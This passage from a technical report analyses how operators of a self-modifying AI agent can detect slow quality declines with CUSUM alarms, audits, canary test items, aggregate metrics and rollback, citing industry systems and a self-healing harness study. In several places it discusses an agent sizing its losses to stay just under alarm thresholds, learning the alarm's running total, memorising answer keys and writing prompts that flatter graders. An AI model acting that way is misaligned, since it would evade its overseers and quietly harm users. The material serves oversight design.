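The nightly alarm has to catch whatever gets past these rules, and the harm it lets through depends on the size of the loss. A convenient unit is the *point-night*, a success rate one point lower for one night. At 1,000 user tasks a day, that is 10 extra failures. With a false alarm interval of 1,000 nights, the CUSUM formulas give:

| Steady loss (points) | Delay, CUSUM set for that loss (nights) | Total harm (point-nights) | Delay, CUSUM set for 0.5 points (nights) | Total harm (point-nights) |
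|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 | 15.5 | 31 | 15.5 |
| 0.1 | 243 | 24.3 | 327 | 32.7 |
| 0.02 | 683 | 13.7 | 786 | 15.7 |

A middle-sized nightly loss does the most damage. A large loss sets off the alarm quickly, while a small one does little harm each night, and random noise would probably set off the alarm within a few years anyway.

A CUSUM works best when it is set for the actual size of the loss, which the operators don't know in advance. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) warns that a CUSUM with too large an allowance for normal variation can hide faults and attacks. In the table, a CUSUM set for a loss of half a point lets a loss of 0.1 points do about a third more harm than one set for 0.1 points.

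Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, studied an adversary who knows the false alarm interval, G, and chooses the size of the loss accordingly. They proved that as G becomes very long, the worst total harm grows in proportion to √G, and the loss that causes it shrinks in proportion to 1/√G.

Total harm before detection is greatest at an intermediate loss size, by a rough argument. For a loss of m standard errors, the detection delay is roughly proportional to 1/m², so total harm is roughly proportional to 1/m and grows as the loss gets smaller. But the delay can't exceed the false alarm interval, G, so total harm can't exceed mG, which falls as the loss gets smaller. Total harm therefore peaks at about √G, where the two limits meet and m is about 1/√G.

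Solving the CUSUM formulas numerically gives the constants. With a standard error of s points, the worst steady loss is about 3.3s/√G points, and it does about 0.77s√G point-nights of harm before the alarm. In the running example:

| False alarm interval (nights) | Harm from a half-point loss (point-nights) | Harm from the worst steady loss (point-nights) | Size of the worst loss (points) | Delay (nights) |
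|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 8 | 0.33 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 24 | 0.10 | 233 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 77 | 0.03 | 2,330 |

Making the interval between false alarms ten times longer therefore more than triples the worst-case harm, while the harm from the half-point drop calculated earlier rises by about 60%. Operators who want to limit the worst case can choose the interval from the largest total harm they would accept. For a limit of 10 point-nights, or 100 extra failures, the interval should be about 170 nights, which means roughly two false alarms a year.

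They could halve the worst total by accepting four times as many false alarms, which would cost about $4,400 more a year with the figures assumed earlier. Running four times as many tasks would also halve it but would cost another $1.75 million. Even the cheaper option may not be worthwhile here, because the worst loss at 1,000 nights causes 243 failures, which cost $4,860 at $20 each. That is little more than the cost of one needless stop, so 1,000 nights is still a reasonable interval. A shorter interval would make sense if each failure cost far more.

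The worst case also takes a long time to develop, so a scheduled review can stop it early. The average of a year's nightly differences has a standard error of about 0.05 points, so a steady loss of 0.1 points would show up at about two standard errors even if the alarm never sounded.

An agent is unlikely to choose the worst size deliberately unless it knows how the alarm works. But if the operators revert changes after every alarm, they tend to remove the losses that the alarm detects quickly and leave the ones it detects slowly. They should hide the alarm's running total from the agent, so that the agent can't learn how much loss it can cause without setting off the alarm.

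### What the repairs cost an honest agent

Cumulative accounting against a fixed reference version is the most valuable fix, because it counters both splitting and resetting. Its direct cost in the running example is about $290,000 a year, half of the nightly runs. It can also seem unfair. In an example from EPA's guidance, a third project needs a full review although it uses no more of the margin than the first, which needed none. EPA notes that measuring the baseline and tracking the total can be so difficult that states may prefer to review every project fully. Operators of a fast agent can't fully test every change, because one full test of a 0.002-point change would take billions of tasks.

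A budget that doesn't refill will eventually stop even a well-behaved agent. Suppose the agent makes 3,650 changes in a year, and their effects on the success rate average zero with a standard deviation of 0.05 points. The success rate then has about a 74% chance of falling at least 1 point below its starting value during the year, which would use up a 1-point budget. For a 3-point budget, the chance is about 32%. The loss is real, so a stop is justified, but it doesn't show that the agent has done anything unusual. People therefore need a way to grant a new budget after a review, and they should record the old loss when they do.

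Capping the number of changes slows improvement as well as degradation. Karpathy's agent found 20 improvements in two days and would have needed ten days to merge them at two a day. In the running example, the same cap would cut the yearly loss from 7.3 points to about 1.5. But by the first-order formula for a slide, the alarm would take 137 nights instead of 47, and users would experience about 380 extra failures before it sounded, up from 220. A cap mainly gives people more time to review each change. Wahi notes that a single edit can replace a large block of text, so the operators should limit the total amount of change as well as the number of edits.

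Hidden tests make it harder for an agent to adapt to the evaluation, but they give an honest agent less to learn from. If the operators show the agent half of the nightly results and base the alarm on the other half, the standard error rises to 1.4 points and a half-point drop takes about 52 nights to detect instead of 31. Rotating the tests among different qualities gives the agent a reason to maintain all of them, but each is tested less often. If the operators test a quality every tenth night, a half-point drop in it would take about 310 nights to detect.

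New tasks and new graders catch different problems. New tasks expose an agent that has memorized old ones, but a grader that gives higher scores to certain phrases will do the same on new tasks. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes the same problem in training models on human preferences, where the usual charts can look healthy while quality falls, and the decline goes unnoticed until someone runs a separate evaluation. Wahi also recommends *canaries*, test items whose recorded answer is deliberately wrong. An agent that gives this answer may have seen the answer key, though coincidence or a bug could also explain it. Canaries do almost no harm to an honest agent if the operators leave them out of its score.

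Finally, the operators can audit a random sample of changes after the agent has merged them. A careful reader may notice a removed safeguard or a prompt that flatters the grader, though an audit can't measure a loss of 0.002 points. Suppose the operators audit 5% of changes, or about 182 a year, at $200 each, for a total of about $36,000. If 1% of all changes contain a fault that a reader would recognize, the operators have an 84% chance of finding at least one within a year. The choice must be random, because an audit of only the largest changes would miss harm spread across many small ones. Audits barely hinder an honest agent, because its changes take effect without waiting. A year without findings is only modest reassurance, because it is still consistent with faults in up to 1.6% of changes, or about 60 a year.

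## Whether an aggregate metric can trigger rollback

Operators can decide before an alarm sounds whether to respond by restoring an earlier version. They do this by setting a *tripwire*, a threshold that triggers an action without further debate when crossed. The simplest kind uses an *aggregate metric*, one number that averages performance over all tasks, users or components. In the running example, such a tripwire would restore an earlier version whenever a CUSUM on the nightly difference reached its threshold.

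### The case for an automatic tripwire

Automatic rollback is fast. Clare Liguori, an Amazon engineer, describes how the company releases software without anyone watching (reprinted in AWS, 2021). When a release sets off a serious alarm, the rollback is often under way before the on-call engineer gets involved. This speed is worth more when the loss is larger. With the costs assumed earlier, a week spent arguing costs $14,000 after a 10-point collapse, but about $1,300 once a slide has reached 0.94 points.

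A tripwire also lets people agree on when to roll back before anyone has a release to defend. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends that everyone with a stake in a service approve its targets beforehand, and that the organization commit to acting on them. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes what can happen without that agreement. The Gandalf system monitors updates to Microsoft's Azure cloud and stops those that seem to cause faults. When it stopped one update in an early test region, the team responsible insisted that the faults were unrelated, and the release manager asked to bypass the decision. Gandalf flagged the update again in the next regions, and the team then found that the update was at fault.

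Averaging also reduces noise. The nightly difference has a standard error of 1 point across all tasks, but 5.8 points for a group that makes up 3% of them, or 48 a night.

### How an average dilutes a loss

If the success rate falls by 10 points on 3% of tasks and stays the same on the rest, the aggregate falls by only 0.3 points. With a false alarm interval of 1,000 nights, a CUSUM tuned to a drop of that size takes about 65 nights to detect it. A CUSUM on the affected 3% alone takes four or five nights. If the same drop affects 3% of users' tasks, or 30 tasks a day, about 195 extra tasks fail before the slower alarm, compared with 13 before the faster one.

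If a group makes up a share q of the tasks and its score drops by d points, the aggregate score drops by qd points. The group's own score shows the full drop, but its standard error is 1/√q times as large. Evidence grows with the square of the ratio of the drop to its standard error, so it accumulates 1/q times as fast in a test on the group alone, or 33 times as fast for a 3% group. The detection delay shrinks by less than that because the faster test needs a higher threshold to keep the same false alarm interval.

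When the loss affects all tasks equally, the aggregate is much better:

| Loss | Aggregate alone (nights) | One 3% group alone (nights) | Aggregate and 33 groups (nights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points on one 3% group | 65 | 4 | 7 |
| Half a point on every task | 31 | 280 | 36 |

In the last column, the aggregate has a false alarm interval of 2,000 nights and each group has an interval of 66,000, which keeps the overall interval at 1,000. Monitoring both adds a few nights' delay in either case but avoids the very long delays. The figures for small groups are approximate because the two versions disagree on only seven or eight of a group's 48 tasks each night.

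#### Gains and changes in the task mix

A gain of only 0.31 points on the other 97% of tasks can also hide the 10-point loss on the remaining 3%, because the two cancel out in the aggregate.

The aggregate can also move because users start asking for different work. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones:

| Situation | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Share of hard tasks | Overall success |
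|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 60% | one third | 80% |
| Same quality, harder work | 90% | 60% | one half | 75% |
| Worse quality, easier work | 88% | 58% | one fifth | 82% |

If a drop in the overall success rate triggered rollback, the system would restore an old version in the second case, where the agent is as good as before, and do nothing in the third, where it has become worse at everything.

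Running both versions on the same tasks removes most of the effect of a changing task mix, but some remains when the versions have different strengths. If the current version is 3 points better than the reference on easy tasks and 3 points worse on hard ones, it leads by 1 point when a third of the tasks are hard and trails by 1 point when two thirds are. Operators can correct for this by calculating the difference for each type of task and combining the results with fixed weights. They should also keep the unweighted figure, because users who now bring harder tasks would do better with the reference version, even though undoing the agent's latest changes would not help them.

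#### Slowdowns that only a few customers notice

Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, reports that a change can hurt only 0.01% of customers, often the largest, and barely affect company-wide metrics because the effect is diluted across millions of customer organizations. Its developers merge tens to hundreds of code changes a day and make thousands of changes to feature flags, the switches that turn features on for some customers.

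Setting one response-time limit for every customer did not work either. It triggered constant alarms for customers whose pages were always slow, and none when a customer's pages slowed from very fast to fast. Atlassian now compares each customer's daily response times on each function with that customer's own history. It excludes unusually heavy individual users, whose bursts of traffic had caused many false alarms.

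In late October 2025, this system detected a slowdown for 20 of the largest customers. An AI agent traced it to a feature flag that had added an uncached network call to every database query, and engineers switched the flag off within hours, before the affected customers noticed. That slowdown was sudden, however. The system compares each customer's performance with its recent history, and a rolling baseline like this can miss a gradual slowdown.

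### How automatic rollback works today

Most automatic rollback happens during a *staged release*, in which a new version first handles a small share of the work and gets more only if it performs well. Engineers call this canarying, which is unrelated to the canary tests described earlier.

Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that fails on 20% of requests. If it handles 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate rises by only 1 percentage point, which can look like ordinary noise. Engineers therefore have to measure each version separately. The guide recommends setting absolute limits as well as comparing the versions, because a faulty version can slow a shared database and make both look equally bad.

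Google and Netflix built Kayenta to automate the comparison of a new software version with the current one. Kaul and Phillips explain in *Introducing Kayenta* that it sends perhaps 1% of traffic to the new version and compares it with a freshly started copy of the current one, since a copy that has been running for weeks may behave differently. Kayenta tests each metric separately, then combines the results into a weighted score from 0 to 100. A high score lets the release continue, a low score triggers a rollback, and a person can decide marginal cases. The weighted score can hide a problem, because a new version that fails completely on a metric with a weight of 5% could still score 95.

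Amazon avoids this with an "aggregate" alarm that goes off when any one of a team's serious alarms does, rather than averaging them. All of the team's releases in progress in that region then roll back. The first machine to run the new version handles at most 10% of requests and has its own alarms, so the other machines' results do not dilute its errors. After each stage, the release is monitored before it continues, for at least an hour after the first machine and 12 hours after the first group of regions. A typical release takes four or five business days to reach every region.

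*Canary analysis* (Davidovich and Chamley, 2019) estimates that staged release can prevent a quarter of incidents at the navigation company Waze. Spotify rolls back 42% of its experiments after separate "guardrail" metrics get worse, according to its *Confidence blog*. Netflix uses sequential tests for its comparisons, according to *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022).

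#### Why slow losses get through

Staged release compares each version with the one just before it, so it has the same weakness as any approval rule that resets its baseline. Each comparison is also short and uses little data. If a new version of the agent in the running example handled a tenth of the 1,000 daily user tasks for 12 hours, it would handle only 50 tasks. The measured difference from the old version would have a standard error of about 6 points, while a day's changes lower performance by only 0.02 points.

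Monitoring also tends to end soon after the release. According to AWS's *Roll back your CloudFormation stack on alarm breach with rollback triggers*, CloudFormation monitors chosen alarms during an update and for a set time afterwards. An alarm that goes off after that does not trigger a rollback.

Gandalf monitors for longer than most systems. One part checks for faults within an hour of an update and produces a decision in about five minutes, while another analyses 30 days of data in about three hours. But Gandalf raises an alarm only when faults exceed a forecast by more than four standard deviations. The forecast uses the previous 30 days and can include a trend, so it would gradually adjust to a steady decline.

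Gandalf's method of attributing faults to updates also suits sudden failures. Faults soon after an update count much more heavily against it than later ones, and older updates are given less weight as time passes. In one case, an update deleted an important folder without causing immediate trouble. A later update failed when it used that folder, and Gandalf attributed the failure to the later update. In the running example, this approach would attribute the loss to the newest changes, though hundreds of earlier ones had caused it.

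Li and colleagues report that 92.4% of Gandalf's alarms about one class of updates were correct, and that no bad update in that class caused a major outage over eight months. These figures measure how well Gandalf prevents serious failures, but provide little evidence about small losses, which would not have counted as missed outages.

### Service error budgets

Some companies use a longer-term limit called a *service error budget*, the number of failures a service may have in a given period. This differs from the statistical error budget, which limits wrong approvals. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out a model policy for a service at Google. If the target is 99.9% success and the service receives a million requests in four weeks, it may fail 1,000 times. Once it exceeds that, the team stops all releases except urgent fixes and security fixes until the service meets its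 target again, but nothing rolls back automatically. The policy makes allowances for failures that the team did not cause, such as a company-wide network fault, and sends disputes about the calculation to the chief technology officer, so people can still disagree about a threshold that was fixed in advance.

A service error budget has a fixed target, so a gradual decline will eventually exhaust it. If the operators in the running example set a target success rate of 78% over four weeks, the slide would exhaust the budget after about 114 days, when the rate would have fallen by almost 2.3 points. The paired nightly comparison would detect the slide in about 47 days.

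During a freeze, the harmful changes behind a slow decline stay in the system, so the success rate does not recover until someone removes them. After an outage ends, by contrast, its failures drop out of the four-week window and releases can resume. If a slow decline levels off just above the target, the freeze never begins.

Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep working during a freeze, unreleased changes pile up, and a series of broken releases is almost inevitable when the freeze ends. An agent that kept writing changes through a 30-day freeze would have 300 waiting. The operators should therefore stop the agent from making any changes except urgent fixes.

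### What a rollback can restore

Automatic rollback normally returns to the version that ran just before the release. This works for a sudden failure that the alarm catches at once, but recovers almost nothing after a slide. Suppose the alarm sounds on night 47, after either a steady slide from the first night or a half-point drop that began 31 nights earlier:

| Version restored | Changes undone | Points recovered after the slide | Points recovered after the drop |
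|---|---|---|---|
| One night earlier | 10 | 0.02 | 0 |
| One week earlier | 70 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 32 nights earlier | 320 | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| Reference version | 470 | 0.94 | 0.5 |

After the drop, the operators have a clear best version to restore, because going back further than necessary only discards more work. But after the slide, each extra night they roll back recovers a little more quality and also discards ten more changes. How far they should go depends on how much they value what those changes added, which an alarm does not measure. Some changes matter more than their effect on the success rate suggests. Undoing a security fix, for example, could reopen a vulnerability without affecting that rate, so the operators should reapply such fixes to whichever version they restore.

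If the agent improved before it declined, the operators should consider the second reference version instead of the original.

#### Data that the old version cannot read

Restoring a complete earlier version avoids the broken combinations that can result from undoing individual changes, but the data may have changed since. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* identifies changes to data formats and communication protocols as the most common reason a rollback is impossible. For example, if a new version starts compressing the files it saves, the old version cannot read them.

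Amazon's engineers change a data format in two phases. They first release a version that can read both formats but still writes the old one, and usually a few days later they release one that writes the new format. They can safely undo either phase by itself, but not both, because the original version can't read the new format. Rolling back one night of changes seldom undoes both phases, but rolling back 47 nights could undo both phases of many format changes.

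The agent's memory raises the same problem. Lonkar notes that undoing a change to memory may require a saved copy or a *reversible migration*, a conversion that the operators can run backwards. Restoring a 47-day-old copy would delete everything users have told the agent since, but keeping the current memory would also keep any harmful entries.

Amazon tests for these problems by installing a new version on half of its test machines, then on all of them, and then going back to the old one. The nightly comparison in the running example can't replace such a test, because it shows that the reference version can still do test tasks but not that it can work with months of live data. The operators should regularly start the reference version on a copy of the current memory and check that it works.

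#### Actions that cannot be undone

Restoring an agent does not undo its past actions. If it has sent emails, paid invoices or edited customers' records, the operators may need *compensating actions*, such as refunds or corrections, and some effects are permanent. Lonkar recommends identifying irreversible actions before a change takes effect and matching the safeguards to the risk. Rewording a prompt might need only a small trial, while a change to payment permissions might need a person to approve every action. Rollback can only limit further harm from irreversible actions, so operators have to rely more on approving them beforehand.

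### The Self-Healing Harness

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, tested a system that does not let a gain in one place offset a loss in another. The agent writes rules for itself after failures, and a separate program, which the agent can't edit, decides which rules to keep. The process has four steps:

1. The program scores the agent's work after every turn. It looks for a lack of progress (ten measurements without a meaningful gain while the best score is below 0.5 out of 1) or a fall of more than 0.15 from the best score.
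2. It records the problem in a workspace that the agent can read.
3. The agent examines the record and writes a new rule.
4. The program replays up to three similar failures and two protected cases with the rule in force. It keeps the rule if the relevant score rises by at least 0.05 on one of the failures and no score falls by that much on any case.

Another check replays all the stored cases with all the current rules together. It fails if any score on any case has dropped by 0.05, even if other scores have improved. The rules are plain text outside the model, so people can read them and remove them one at a time.

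Tayebati and colleagues ran four models on four sets of tasks, with and without the harness. The agents proposed 2,306 rules and the program kept 1,244. Of 383 rules it rejected after replay, 211 fixed the original failure but harmed a case that had worked before. A system that checked only the original failure would have kept all 211. Some of that harm may have been noise, because agents vary from run to run and nobody repeated the replays to see whether the program would make the same decisions.

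Average task scores were higher with the harness in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the gains were statistically clear. In the largest comparison, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. The harness also raised total costs by 72% and made runs take 1.7 to 7 times as long.

One run got worse as its rules accumulated. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 1.7 points higher with the harness than without it in the first quarter of the tasks, but 1.6 points lower in the last quarter. The average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, although each had passed the test for new rules. The rules may have given conflicting advice, or the longer text may have distracted the model. Only five runs had records detailed enough to show such a trend, and the chance that at least one of five would show a trend this strong by luck is about one in ten.

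The check on all the rules together could not have caught this decline. It covered only stored failures, while the loss was spread across the whole stream of tasks and was mostly too small to lower any one case by 0.05. Replaying an old case might also fail to reproduce how the agent searched a much larger set of rules. The average over the whole run did not reveal the decline either, because it was still 0.4 points above the baseline. Comparing each quarter's average with that of an unmodified agent on the same tasks did reveal it. Checks on individual cases are therefore a poor substitute for an aggregate metric when the harm is small in each case but spread across many.

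The experiment has other limits. Tayebati and colleagues did not test an agent that keeps every rule immediately, so they can't say how much of the gain came from rejecting bad rules. They also assume the agent does not try to get around the program. Each run used a single random seed, although an early rule can influence everything that follows. Replay was impossible on Terminal-Bench, and a weaker trial over three later sessions rejected no rules.

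### Responses short of a full rollback

An alarm can trigger milder responses than restoring an old version:

| Response | Effect on the loss | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze: stop further changes | Stops it growing | Useful changes have to wait |
| Shadow run: give an older version copies of real tasks and discard its answers | None until the operators switch versions | Misleading if the versions share data, and dangerous if they can both act on the outside world |
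| Partial revert: undo a suspect group of changes | Recovers part of it | Requires attribution, and changes that come out cleanly |
| Full rollback | Recovers everything lost since the restored version | Discards good changes too, and may be impossible |

A shadow run, which Google calls traffic teeing, tests whether an older version would serve users better. Confirming a gain of 0.94 points with 80% power takes about 14,000 paired tasks, or two weeks of real use in the running example. Continued degradation would cost about $2,600 in that time, less than the assumed cost of one needless stop.

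The right false alarm interval depends on the response to an alarm, because a false alarm that discards hundreds of useful changes costs far more than one that delays a few. If a needless rollback costs $40,000 instead of $4,000, the best interval by the earlier cost formula is ten times longer, or 10,000 nights. The operators can use one CUSUM with two thresholds, so that the agent freezes at 4.87 and the operators consider a rollback at 7.14.

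After a half-point drop, the total typically reaches the first threshold in 31 nights and the second in 49. The slide would have reached 0.94 points by the time of the freeze, which is large enough to bring the total to the second threshold in about another week. If the first alarm was false, the total has about a 10% chance of reaching the second threshold before it returns to zero. The freeze also makes the evidence easier to interpret, because all later nightly measurements are of the same version.

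### When an aggregate is enough

An aggregate metric can safely trigger a full rollback without human review if all of these conditions hold:

- The metric measures the harm that matters, which OpenAI's launch tests for the GPT-4o update did not.
- A fault would affect most tasks about equally, as it might for an agent with one narrow job. Otherwise each important group needs its own alarm.
- Both versions run the same tasks, and a change in the task mix can't move the result.
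- The loss is sudden and recent, so the restore point is clear and few good changes are lost.
- The operators have recently tested the restoration on live data, and going back would not conflict with anything the agent has done since.

A steady decline fails the fourth condition even when it meets the others, so the aggregate should automatically stop further changes, but people should choose the restore point. The same applies when the agent may not have caused the loss, for example if the gap appeared the same night as a new base model.

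In the running example, the single-night alarm at −4 points is a reasonable trigger for automatic rollback, provided a fault would be broad and the data formats are unchanged. The rollback would restore the previous night's version and undo only ten changes. But the alarm should measure the fall from the average difference of recent nights, not from zero. If the current version were already 1 point below the reference, an alarm measured from zero would go off by chance about once every two years, and restoring the previous night's version would not recover that point.
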